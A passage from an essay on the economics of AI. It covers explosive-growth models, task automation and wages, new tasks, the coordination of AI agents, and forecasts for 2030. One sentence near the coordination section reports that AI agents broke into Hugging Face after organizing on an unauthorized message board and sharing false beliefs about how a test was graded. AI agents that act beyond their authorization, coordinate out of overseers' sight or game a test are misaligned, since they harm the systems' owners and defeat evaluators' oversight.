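It also depends heavily on the assumption that tasks combine with an elasticity of exactly one, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. Under this assumption, if AI workers do 13% of the tasks, each doubling of their number raises total work by the same percentage, however many there already are. With an elasticity of one half, further doublings soon add almost nothing, as the table shows.

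| Size of the AI workforce | Total work, elasticity of 1 | Total work, elasticity of ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times larger | 1.8 times | 1.15 times |
| 10,000 times larger | 3.3 times | 1.15 times |
| 1 million times larger | 6.0 times | 1.15 times |

Davidson and colleagues call this "endogenous dampening" and consider such bottlenecks important to the economics of AI. They don't treat the 13% as a prediction for an economy with these bottlenecks.

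History also gives reason to doubt the number. Since 1950, machines have taken over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, or 13% about every eight years, without causing an explosion in growth. Davidson and colleagues could reply that a welding robot doesn't help design the next robot, whereas AI workers could do research in every sector at once. That difference does affect how strong the feedback loops are, but human tasks would still dampen them.

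### Why the two papers disagree

Much of the disagreement is about the elasticity. Both the 13% threshold and the six-year simulation leave out bottlenecks, while Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of 0.3. Their historical data support a value below one. With an elasticity of one, each task keeps a fixed share of total spending, so if tasks were equally important, capital's share of income should have risen along with the share of tasks that machines do, from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. It rose only from 35% to 42%. Each automated task's share of spending must have shrunk as machines got cheaper, which happens when the elasticity is below one. The shares of tasks are ChatGPT's estimates, but they would have to be badly wrong to remove a gap that large.

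A low elasticity doesn't rule out very fast growth, provided machines keep taking over new tasks fast enough. Davidson and colleagues reach this conclusion when they add bottlenecks to their model, and it also follows from Jones and Tonetti's. There, when capital's share of income is stable, growth is roughly

growth = people's improvement + automation rate ÷ (1 − *e*)

If people improve by 0.5% a year and the elasticity is 0.3, growth of 20% a year requires machines to take over about 14% of the remaining human tasks every year. That is eight times the rate since 1950 and would halve the tasks left to people in less than five years.

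In Jones and Tonetti's model, this pace depends on how quickly machines become cheaper than workers, and it starts at 1.7% or 4%. In Davidson and colleagues' six-year simulation, the automated shares are assumptions. Neither model includes the work of noticing what a machine could do next, although the need for that work slowed the spread of electric motors. The historical rate of 1.7% already reflects such delays. An AI system that found tasks and automated them without waiting for people could raise the rate considerably, even if machines became no better at the tasks. Nobody has measured how much these delays lowered the rate, so it is unknown how far such a system could raise it.

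Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, raises another problem with the January version of Jones and Tonetti's model. In the model, each new idea improves machines by the same proportion at every task. If machines today are a hundred times worse at nursing than at arithmetic, compared with people, they will still be a hundred times worse after decades of progress. Coey expects companies to direct research at the bottlenecks instead, because that is more profitable.

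The incentive is large. A small improvement in a task raises output by roughly the size of the improvement times the task's share of spending. Making software 10% better would add about 0.2% to output, while making all the work people do 10% better would add more than 6%.

But companies had the same incentive throughout the period that Jones and Tonetti's calibration covers, as Clancy pointed out to Besiroglu. The historical pace therefore already reflects whatever research they directed at bottlenecks. Coey's objection could change the result only if research on bottlenecks became more successful, or much more plentiful, than it used to be. AI might achieve this for tasks that are hard because nobody has worked out how to do them, but it would help less with a drug trial that has to wait for participants to have heart attacks.

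Coey also objects that the model can't represent AI improving AI, because it has only one kind of idea. He suggests treating digital workers as a separate input whose number can grow through investment. Davidson and colleagues' model has both features. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build, and his essay does not estimate how much faster growth would be.

His remaining doubt is that Jones and Tonetti keep the exponents *a* and *b* fixed, when AI could change both. Systems that have read the whole scientific literature might make it easier to build on old ideas, which would raise *b*. Better-aimed experiments might raise *a*. The next table shows the value *c* would have to exceed for growth to explode, and whether the values of *c* from the two simulations exceed it.

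| *a* | *b* | *c* must exceed | Past patterns (*c* = 2.85) | Computers (*c* = 6.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | 3 | no | yes |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | −2 | 6 | no | yes, barely |
| 0.5 | −1 | 4 | no | yes |

AI could also lower *a*. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that standard growth models assume research can be divided among any number of workers. In these models, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether it goes from 100 to 200 or from 100 million to 200 million. This may have been a reasonable approximation while the number of researchers grew by a few percent a year. It is much less plausible for a sudden increase to billions of AI researchers, since many experiments can't begin until somebody has seen the results of earlier ones. Epoch AI still considers a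 technological explosion probable if AI automates research. But economists estimate *a* using data from periods with far fewer researchers, and it could be much lower when there are billions.

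## Who does the new tasks: people or machines

Machines have taken over one task after another for two centuries, yet most adults still have jobs. This is partly because new kinds of work kept appearing, as Autor and colleagues' count of new job titles shows. Jones and Tonetti's growth model leaves out new work because it keeps the list of tasks fixed. If the list can grow, wages depend on whether people or machines do the new tasks. In the billing office, the system wrote the carton routine itself, so the new task didn't create a job for anyone.

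### A race between automation and new tasks

The standard model of new tasks comes from *The Race between Machine and Man* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2015). It arranges the economy's tasks in a line from simplest to most complex. Machines do the tasks up to a certain point on the line, and people do the rest. Automation moves that point upwards. A new task enters at the top, as a more complex version of an existing one, and the simplest task drops out at the bottom, so the number of tasks stays the same.

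Suppose the line initially runs from task 1 to task 100, and machines do the first 40. Over ten years, machines take over tasks 41 to 50.

| | Tasks in use | Machines do | People do |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1–100 | 40 | 60 |
| No new tasks | 1–100 | 50 | 50 |
| Ten new tasks, done by people | 11–110 | 40 | 60 |
| Ten new tasks, done by machines | 11–110 | 50 | 50 |

If every task receives the same share of spending, labor's share of income starts at 60%. It is still 60% after ten years if people do the ten new tasks, even though machines have taken over ten old ones. The economy also grows, because people are more productive at the new tasks than at the ones that dropped out.

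The full model adds a profit motive that makes new tasks arrive as fast as machines take over old ones. Suppose an hour of some task costs $30 with a worker and $24 with a machine, so automating it saves $6. An inventor could instead create a new task that only people can do and that customers value at $36 an hour, which also earns $6. If a burst of automation then lowers wages by 10%, to $27, while the machine still costs $24, automating the old task saves only $3 and the new task earns $9. Inventors switch to creating new tasks, demand for workers rises and wages recover.

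This correction can fail. In *The Race between man and machine*, a short account of the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) say the incentive may not be strong enough. According to the abstract of the journal version, *The Race between Man and Machine*, machines end up doing every task if capital stays cheap enough relative to wages in the long run. The 2015 draft adds a case that more closely resembles AI. If inventing ways to automate becomes permanently easier, the economy may stabilize again, but with machines doing more of the tasks and labor receiving a smaller share of income.

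Firms may also automate too much. Suppose the $30 worker would earn only $22 in the next best job. Replacing that worker with a $24 machine saves the firm $6, but the economy has spent $24 to free labor worth $22. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that the market then puts too much research into automation and too little into new tasks.

### The assumption that people have the advantage

In 1952 the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses, which engines had made redundant. Acemoglu and Restrepo reply that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new, more complex tasks. The model's reassuring result depends on this assumption. The last row of the table has as many new tasks as the row above, but machines do them from the start, so people lose ten tasks, as they would with no new tasks.

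Evidence from the 1980s supports the assumption. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that the faster growth of occupations with many new job titles accounted for 29% of the growth in US employment during that decade. But at that time, usually no machine could do a new task until somebody designed one, and in the meantime a person could learn the task from a colleague in a few days or weeks. A general-purpose AI system can often attempt a task as soon as somebody describes it, and with auto-automation nobody has to describe it.

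The economist Daniel Susskind argues that people confuse the demand for work with the demand for human work. A richer economy needs more things done, but the work will go to people or machines depending on which do it best for the price. But he expects some tasks to remain for people even if machines become better at everything. Audiences still prefer to watch people play chess, although computers have been stronger for decades, and many people think a human should make certain moral decisions.

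He also gives a more general reason, comparative advantage, though it doesn't guarantee good wages. Suppose that in an hour a machine can review 1,000 contracts or clean ten rooms, while a person can review two contracts or clean one room. In the time it takes to clean a room, the machine could review 100 contracts and the person only two, so it makes sense for the person to do the cleaning. But if an hour of the machine's time costs $1, it can clean a room for 10 cents, so nobody will pay the person more than 10 cents an hour. There is still work for people to do, as Susskind accepts, but it may not pay enough to live on.

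### Whether human work has an upper limit

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, question whether new tasks are really new. They break work down into very small mental steps, which they call atomistic tasks. Prompt engineering, a job that appeared with language models, consists of deciding what you want, writing a request, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. People had done all of these for centuries. If machines can already do every step, a new job made from the same steps gives people no advantage.

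Korinek and Suh rank these steps by complexity, ideally measured by the computing power a machine needs to perform them. Automation reaches more complex steps as computing power grows. The effect on wages depends on whether there is a limit to how complex the steps can be.

The human brain has finite computing power, so there may be a most complex task that people can do. In that case machines reach it in finite time, and wages collapse to what a machine earns for the same work. The fall can begin well before machines do everything. Displaced workers crowd into the remaining tasks, until one more worker there is worth no more than one more machine. This happens when the automated share of tasks reaches

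(*K*/*L*) ÷ (1 + *K*/*L*)

Here *K*/*L* is capital per worker, where one unit of capital does as much of an automated task as one worker. With ten units per worker, the threshold is 10/11, or 91%. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples with this much capital, wages climb steeply until machines do about 83% of the tasks, then fall by about 85%. So steadily rising wages would be poor evidence that wages won't fall later.

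The other possibility is that some tasks always remain beyond the reach of automation. Wages then depend on how fast automation advances relative to saving. Automation pushes people into fewer tasks, but saving adds machines, which make the remaining human work more valuable. The table shows the results of Korinek and Suh's formulas for the values they chose for their simulations.

| Share of remaining human tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth per year |
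|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 20% | none, after a collapse |

Faster automation benefits workers as long as machines take over no more than 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above 18%, wages collapse, even though there are always tasks that only people can do. These thresholds are very optimistic because the chosen values imply that the economy eventually saves 56% of its output. If it saved 25%, the same formulas imply that wages would collapse above 2.5% a year, which is not far above the 1.7% that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the period since 1950.

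In one simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, but many harder tasks remain unautomated. After about nine years, the economy has built enough machines to make workers scarce again, and wages start to rise. Society could produce a similar result by reserving some jobs for people. Korinek and Suh call such jobs "nostalgic" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples.

Two extensions of the model change the results a great deal. If production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, wages eventually fall even when the list of human tasks has no end. If this input receives 10% of income and automation continues at its usual pace, wages peak after about ten years. If machines also take over research, the effect is the opposite. Wages may still fall to what a machine earns, but that amount keeps rising as technology improves, so workers share in the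 gain. Wages could therefore collapse relative to the rest of the economy without leaving people poorer than they are today.

### Learning new tasks from old data

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, offer a reason why people might have an advantage in new tasks at first and then lose it. People can learn a task from a few examples, while AI systems need a lot of data but can go on improving after a person would have stopped. In their model, doing a task produces data about it, the data makes machines better at it, and firms switch to machines once that is cheaper. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to

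(data)^*η*

where *η* (eta) is between 0 and 1. The simulations mostly use 0.2, which means that doubling the data makes machines about 15% more productive.

Data about one task can also help with similar ones, which Farboodi and colleagues call a spillover. A system trained on thousands of office leases will probably do fairly well on its first equipment lease, but it won't learn from those leases how to repair the equipment. Farboodi and colleagues use a fixed list of tasks in their main model, but they discuss informally what would happen if the list grew.

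If spillovers are weak, people do each new task first and produce the data that lets a machine replace them. If spillovers are strong, data from similar tasks lets machines take over a new one soon after it appears, and automation can "bootstrap itself". Machines have less data to learn from when new tasks arrive quickly, because the most similar existing tasks are then new too, rather than years old.

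The number of new tasks people do depends heavily on how soon machines take them over. If ten new tasks appear each year and people do each one for 20 years, then at any time people are doing 200 fairly new tasks. If machines take over after six months, people are doing five, and 400 new tasks would have to appear each year to get back to 200. With auto-automation, the delay is close to zero, so even a very large number of new tasks would employ hardly anyone.

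Despite this, Farboodi and colleagues find that the last human tasks disappear slowly if the stock of machines is fixed. When tasks are complements, or only moderately easy to substitute, people's share of tasks eventually shrinks in proportion to

(time)^(−*η* ÷ (1 − *η*))

With *η* at 0.2, the exponent is −¼, so people's share halves each time the total elapsed time grows 16-fold. If people did 10% of tasks after 20 years, and this long-run pattern had already set in, they would still do 5% after 320 years. Machines could do these tasks, but it wouldn't be worth taking the machines away from other work. The result depends heavily on *η*. With *η* at one half, people's share would fall to 5% after 40 years. In the simulations, spillovers boost automation but don't change how slowly it finishes.

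Spillovers can even delay the automation of some tasks. Suppose data from one kind of programming is very useful for another, but not for plumbing. Machines become so productive at programming that companies use them there, and automate plumbing later than they would have if machines had improved at programming more slowly.

The slow finish disappears if the economy can keep adding machines. More output then pays for more machines, which produce more data, which makes all the machines more productive. Once machines do almost everything, the percentage growth rate of the stock of data is proportional to the stock's size raised to the power *η*. With *η* at 0.2, each doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before. If the first took ten years, infinitely many would fit into about 77 years. This is the same kind of explosion as in the models where ideas produce more ideas, but it requires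 no researchers. Wages still eventually stop growing, because people's work trains the machines that replace them.

This result assumes that data never goes out of date, that every producer can use it for free, and that more of it always makes machines more productive, without limit. Farboodi and colleagues base the link between data and productivity on how language models' prediction errors fall with more training data, and acknowledge that treating this as a measure of economic productivity is a substantial assumption. Companies also guard their data, and if each could learn only from its own work, automation would presumably be slower than in the model.

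### When a new task is one more weak link

An economy that invents tasks faster will not necessarily produce more, because a new task can be one more weak link. The size of the effect follows from Jones and Tonetti's production function. Suppose 100 equally good workers divide their time evenly among *n* tasks. If all tasks matter equally, output is proportional to

*n*^(1 ÷ (*e* − 1))

where *e* is the elasticity of substitution. With an elasticity of 2, going from ten tasks to eleven raises output by 10%. With an elasticity of one half, it lowers output by 17%. A hospital that adds a new form to every admission, for example, leaves its staff less time for patients.

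If machines can do the eleventh task in unlimited quantities, output doesn't fall, because nobody has to leave the other ten to do it. Output rises only if the new task makes another one easier, as the carton routine does by preventing disputes.

Jones and Tonetti avoid the problem by modeling new procedures instead, which firms adopt only if they are cheaper. Acemoglu and Restrepo avoid it by having each new task replace an old one. Jones and Tonetti also tried adding a layer of products above the tasks, so that people value variety in products but each product still needs all of its tasks. Video calls, for example, would then benefit the economy even though a call fails without sound. They found that this layer made the model much more complicated while many of its predictions stayed the same, so they left it for future work.

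### More products, but thinner research

New products can also absorb research that would otherwise speed up growth. In *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, the economist Philip Trammell describes models that use this idea to explain why more researchers have not produced faster growth. Second-wave models assume that researchers spread out over more products, not that ideas get harder to find. If 1,000 researchers work on 100 products, each product has ten researchers. With 10,000 researchers and 1,000 products, each product still has ten, so it improves at the same rate as before. Customers have more choice, but growth does not keep accelerating.

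Trammell's best guess is that progress per researcher has slowed mostly, but not entirely, because ideas have become harder to find. Evidence that individual products have become harder to improve doesn't rule out the second-wave account, because entrepreneurs might keep replacing those products with new ones that still have room for improvement. In that case, finding new products would matter a great deal.

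He also noticed a strange implication of nearly all these models. Suppose the economy put its original 1,000 researchers on ten products instead of 100. Each product would have ten times as many researchers and, if progress is proportional to their number, would improve ten times as fast. In these models, enough of the old products can also make up for a lack of new ones. Taken literally, the models imply that an economy could produce unlimited output in almost no time by narrowing its range of products ever further. Any country or large company could have tried some version of this, and it seems unlikely that all of them missed it.

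Trammell sees two ways to resolve this, with very different consequences for automated research. One is that adding researchers to a single product soon stops helping. Perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. After full automation, robots would still build more robots, faster as technology improved, but there would be a limit to how fast technology could improve. If that limit were 2% a year and the economy were growing at 20%, the growth rate would take about 35 years to reach 40%.

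The other possibility, which Trammell considers much less plausible, is that research really has been hugely inefficient. Each entrepreneur needs a patent or a trade secret to make money, so companies keep developing slightly different products instead of improving the same ones together. AI researchers could then produce extremely fast growth just by coordinating better, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than human researchers were generations ago. A system that instead kept launching new products could find many new tasks without changing growth much.

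### Work that growth can do without

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts with AI that can do every kind of work if it has enough computing power, which is where most of these models end. Computing power is still limited at any moment, so it may not be worth using for everything. Restrepo therefore asks which work an economy needs in order to keep growing.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow forever without more and more of it, or if its value rises without limit. Possible examples are producing energy, growing food and advancing science. Work is supplementary if the economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of it and its price need not soar. He suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics are supplementary. People would miss this work if it were scarce, but the shortage would not be a crisis.

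As computing power grows, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, although people may continue to do some of it alongside them. If they didn't, output from the automated tasks would keep growing while the human bottlenecks stayed the same size, and the value of relieving those bottlenecks would rise until automation was worth any price. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human. In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, output becomes

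output = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace everybody's work, and *A* is the output from each unit of that power. In this economy, people's output and computers' output are added together, so more machines don't make workers more valuable as they do today. If replacing an hour of an accountant's work takes $5 worth of computing, the accountant can't earn more than $5 an hour for long.

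Labor's share of income is then at most *H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*), which falls towards zero as *Q* grows. Restrepo's rough figures are about 10^21 operations a second for the world's computers and 10^15 to 10^18 for each human brain. For eight billion people, *H* would be about 8,000 to 8 million times today's *Q*. Labor's share would be at most half once *Q* had grown that much, which would take about 8 to 13 years if *Q* grew 3.3 times a year, the rate Davidson and colleagues report for AI computing power. The calculation assumes that AI systems need as much computing power as a brain, but they may need far more or far less.

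Restrepo expects average wages to end up higher than before AI reached this stage, which may conflict less than it seems with the wage collapse Korinek and Suh describe. In their basic model, where technology is otherwise fixed, wages rise far above the level they would have had without automation, then fall back only to that level, though workers who remember the peak would still feel much poorer.

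The economy in Restrepo's model also grows without exploding, even when AI does all the essential research. He takes the growth of computing power as given, so a richer economy can't use its extra income to build chips faster. Growth explodes in Farboodi and colleagues' model because output can pay for more machines.

New tasks hardly change Restrepo's conclusion. If a new task is a bottleneck, machines will end up doing it. If it is supplementary, people may keep it, but only because their wages are too low to make automation worthwhile.

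The cap on wages might not hold for work that customers value because a person does it. Restrepo thinks enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist over a tireless team of superhuman experts. He may be right about therapy, since patients mainly want to get better. Chess is different, because no amount of computing power can make a machine a human champion. If fans always spent 1% of their income on human tournaments, the players' earnings would grow as fast as the fans' incomes.

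## What slows the effect on the economy, and what figures and forecasts show

In most growth models, a machine takes over a task as soon as it is cheaper than a person, and output rises at once. In a real company, output rises when the workers whose time is saved do other useful work, either there or somewhere else. Suppose the carton routine saves the billing office 40 hours a week. If the clerks only answer their email sooner, the company sells no more than before and GDP stays the same. If they are to run a new delivery route, the company first needs a van, a permit and customers.

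So the effect of a solved task on GDP depends on adoption, reorganization, investment, permission and demand. Korinek, who now leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, says in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy* (2026) that even amazing AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it. A system that found its own tasks could speed up adoption and reorganization, because it would find the disputes without a manager's help and could suggest better uses of the clerks' time. It would have less influence over permits, customer demand and investment in vans.

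### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push economic growth to between 10% and 15% a year, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They hold this view even though they think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way and that growth theory doesn't rule out double-digit growth.

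They advise people to first estimate how rich the economy will be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate that implies. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year becomes ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. Growth also has to build up from today's rate. If it stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% over the next ten for the economy to double in 15 years.

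This arithmetic helps catch careless forecasts, but it doesn't show that the large numbers are wrong. In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu pointed out that growth is much faster now than before the industrial revolution, and that farming societies probably grew much faster than hunter-gatherers had (Clancy and Besiroglu). Someone extrapolating from past growth in 1700 would have dismissed a forecast of today's incomes as absurd.

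Moll and Imas have also bet that US GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would win even if growth reached 12%, so the bet tests the boldest predictions rather than their own baseline.

They argue that double-digit growth requires all of the following:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what machines produce.
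3. Somebody buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively.

These five conditions aren't independent. Very large profits, for example, would encourage companies both to adopt AI and to invest in it. Multiplying the conditions' probabilities as if they were independent would therefore make the outcome look too unlikely. If each had a 70% chance, the result would be only 17%. The condition about research may also be unnecessary, since Trammell and Korinek found that fully automating production could be enough.

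The profit motive is also the best reply to doubts about adoption. Labor costs the US economy roughly $18 trillion a year. If AI could do a tenth of that work at half the price, it would save $900 billion a year, and companies that didn't use it would risk losing customers to cheaper rivals. Clancy's objection that companies have always had an incentive to automate still applies, but a machine that could also do much of the work of reorganizing a company would be new.

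### Spending, physical limits, buyers and permission

GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending, so a product that becomes almost free adds little to growth. Suppose machine-made goods account for 30% of spending and their output grows by 50% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. The economy then grows by about 16% a year. If falling prices cut the machine-made share of spending to 10%, growth drops to about 7%, and at a share of 3% it drops to about 3.4%, even though machine-made output still grows by 50% a year.

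Moll and Imas list several things that could draw spending away from automated goods, including jobs too messy to automate, services that depend on personal relationships, and scarce physical inputs. With auto-automation, spending on machine-made goods could stay high even as each product became cheap, if AI systems kept finding new products that people wanted and machines could make. There is still little evidence that AI systems can do this. Fable 5.2 found a plausible business for Mollick, but it is not yet known whether customers will pay.

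Physical work limits research as well as production. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports estimates by Benjamin Jones and co-authors that if AI did all research work requiring no physical activity, output could rise as much as 15-fold in computer science and statistics, but only three- or fourfold in chemistry and biology. If every part of a project is necessary and AI does its part instantly, these gains imply that physical work takes up about 7% of the time in the first two fields and 25% to 33% in the other two.

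Laboratories can avoid some of this delay by running experiments in parallel. Suppose each of 1,000 candidate materials needs a two-week test. A laboratory with room for ten tests at a time would need almost four years, but one with room for all 1,000 would need only two weeks, though someone would have to build it first. If simulation reliably ruled out 900 of the candidates, the smaller laboratory would finish in 20 weeks. Neither method helps much when each test depends on the result of the last one, and researchers still need real measurements to find out whether they can trust the simulation.

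Demand could fall for several years if automation moved income from workers to the owners of machines faster than investment or policy responded. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* quotes a stronger argument by the writer Martin Ford, that mass production must eventually decline if machines take most jobs, because workers are also the customers. This argument is incomplete, because every dollar of sales is also somebody's income. Total demand falls only if the owners neither spend nor invest the income they gain. They might well invest it, since a fast-growing economy needs more chips, power plants and robots. A government could also tax some of the gains and give the money to people who had lost their jobs.

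Permission is harder to analyze because it depends on politics. An AI system might design a power station in a day, but the developer would still need planning consent and a connection to the grid. High growth elsewhere would put governments under pressure to speed up these approvals. If one country grew by 15% a year and an equally rich one restricted AI and grew by 2%, the first would be more than three times as rich as the second after ten years. But this pressure appears only once a country has shown that such growth is possible, and voters who expect to lose their jobs may oppose faster approvals.

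Cyberattacks would slow growth for long only if they got steadily worse, because damage that stayed at the same share of GDP every year would lower the level of output but not its later growth. AI can also help defend software, judging by Claude's security proofs. Caution may have a more lasting effect, since a company that fears an attack may give its agents too little access to find new problems. For example, an agent wouldn't find the problem with the cartons if it couldn't read the invoices.

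### Coordination as a second threshold

Even very capable AI may change the economy little if many AI agents can't work together. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, distinguish competence (skill at individual tasks) from coordination (how well a firm's members work together). They argue that improvements in the two have very different effects.

In their main example, a firm's competence depends on its average skills at coding and writing, and a weakness in either holds it back. A coder who scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing has a competence of 1.8 when working alone, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. Together they average 5 at each skill and have a competence of 5. An AI system that scored 3 at both would beat either person but lose to the pair if it cost the same. This is one reason a model can outperform the average professional on a benchmark without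 replacing many firms.

Better competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in a firm of any size. Coordination determines how large a firm should be, because growing firms gain from dividing up the work but lose time to meetings, misunderstandings and conflicting aims. In the example, the size that gives the most output per worker is

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − *c*) − 1

where *c* measures coordination. Ordinary workers have a *c* of 0.75, so their best size is six people. At 0.9 it would be about 16, and at 0.99 it would be 174. Once *c* passes 1, the formula no longer applies, because a larger firm always produces more per worker. Imas and colleagues call AI beyond this threshold "supercooperative". In a large enough market, a single giant AI firm would then produce almost everything, although human firms could survive in smaller markets.

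Jobs could disappear suddenly even before AI reached this threshold. In one simulation, all twelve coders and writers keep their jobs as AI coordination slowly improves from 0.80. Near 0.85, all-AI firms become cheaper than all-human firms, and all twelve lose their jobs at once. An improvement that barely changed any benchmark score could therefore cause large job losses.

Current AI agents are far from supercooperative. In experiments that Imas and colleagues cite, doubling the number of agents in a team raises its output by about 40% to 60%, because output grows in proportion to the number of agents raised to a power between 0.48 and 0.68. These figures understate the value of larger teams, which also finish sooner. But OpenAI's Noam Brown attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to agents working together, and the rest to single agents working for longer.

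One agent might find the carton problem by itself, but thousands of agents looking for their own tasks across a large company would need to coordinate well. They would have to avoid duplicating work, agree on priorities and share what they had learned. If they did this badly, people would have to manage them, and the number of managers would limit the number of useful agents. Beyond the threshold, a company could keep adding agents without adding managers.

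That would remove one obstacle to auto-automation, but agents would still have to work out what is worth making. The model leaves this problem out, because every firm in it makes the same product. Agents could cooperate perfectly on a useless or harmful task. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they had organized themselves through an unauthorized message board, where they shared false beliefs about how the test would be graded.

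### What the figures show so far

AI's clearest effect on the US economy so far is the money companies are spending on it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, reports that investment in data centers has climbed sharply and that prices of memory chips and software have risen enough to add to inflation. The effects on productivity growth appear small, and the recent pickup in productivity seems to have started mostly before generative AI spread. The effects on jobs are also small and somewhat mixed, although there are signs of change among early-career workers.

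Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, but later figures don't show a productivity boom either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years.

GDP grew much faster in the same quarter, at an annual rate of 4.3% according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, or about 1.1% in three months. The government had raised its earlier estimate because of consumer spending and business investment, which the AI build-out was fueling. Building a data center adds to GDP whether or not anyone later makes good use of it.

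Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. The increase is about 1% of US GDP, so it would add roughly one percentage point to growth that year if the companies spent all of it on American goods and labor. The true contribution is smaller because they also build abroad and import equipment, although other companies are building data centers too. The economist Jason Furman, cited by EconoTimes, says the build-out and rising share prices have clearly supported demand, while the evidence for AI-related productivity gains is early and debatable.

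About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December, but many use it for very little. Korinek, Jones and colleagues estimate in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026) that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14% of the work people do, and that people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. If AI made this work about 40% more productive, TFP would be about 0.3% higher than without AI. An effect of that size, spread over two years, would be almost impossible to separate from ordinary economic fluctuations.

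National figures are even less informative about auto-automation. An industry that makes up 2% of GDP, as software does, could grow by 25% in a year and add only half a percentage point to national growth. AI systems might therefore be finding and automating their own tasks throughout the software industry before the effect became obvious in GDP. A surge in productivity wouldn't prove that they were, because it could come from people giving AI more work. Surveys of adoption count a company as a user of AI whether it asks an agent to convert cartons to items or the agent discovers the problem itself.

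Company records would be more useful. They could show how many of the routines in use began with a problem an agent found without being asked, and how many were still running a year later. Imas and colleagues want benchmarks that measure how output changes with the number of AI copies, and surveys that track firms' spending on AI and staff. A company launching more successful products with fewer managers and planners would be a stronger sign that AI was directing the work.

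### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues start all their scenarios from the same readings for mid-2026 and vary what happens next. The effect on productivity is approximately

TFP gain = 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*

Here 0.6 is labor's share of income, *m* is the share of work AI can affect, *d* is the share of that work people or firms do with AI, and *a* is the productivity gain, measured as a natural logarithm. In the substantial scenario, the overall gain is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%.

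| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can affect (*m*) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI (*d*) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is in use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
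| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

GDP would grow by 2% a year without AI, so the modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to annual growth. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. The scenarios differ mostly after 2027, so today's data can't rule any of them out.

The same kind of formula lies behind much more cautious forecasts. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the assumptions behind two of them. Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate is a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel got 6.8%. Aghion and Bunel assumed that AI affects three times as much of the economy, that firms find about twice as much of that work profitable to automate, and that the savings are 50% larger. Multiplied together, these differences produce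 the tenfold gap.

In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by much more than the 13% gain in TFP, mostly because the economy has 56% more capital than it would have without AI. In the model, capital is normally worth about three and a half years of output, so 56% more capital is roughly $66 trillion. To accumulate it by 2030, investors would have to invest an average of almost $19 trillion a year more than they otherwise would, in an economy that now produces a little over $30 trillion a year. Some of the money could come from abroad, but somebody would still have to make the equipment.

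Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than historical saving rates would provide. They expect the extra capital to be largely computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and companies can build in a year or two. If the supply of capital responds less to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario ends up 21% higher instead of 32%. Even the smaller gain would require about $11 trillion a year of extra investment.

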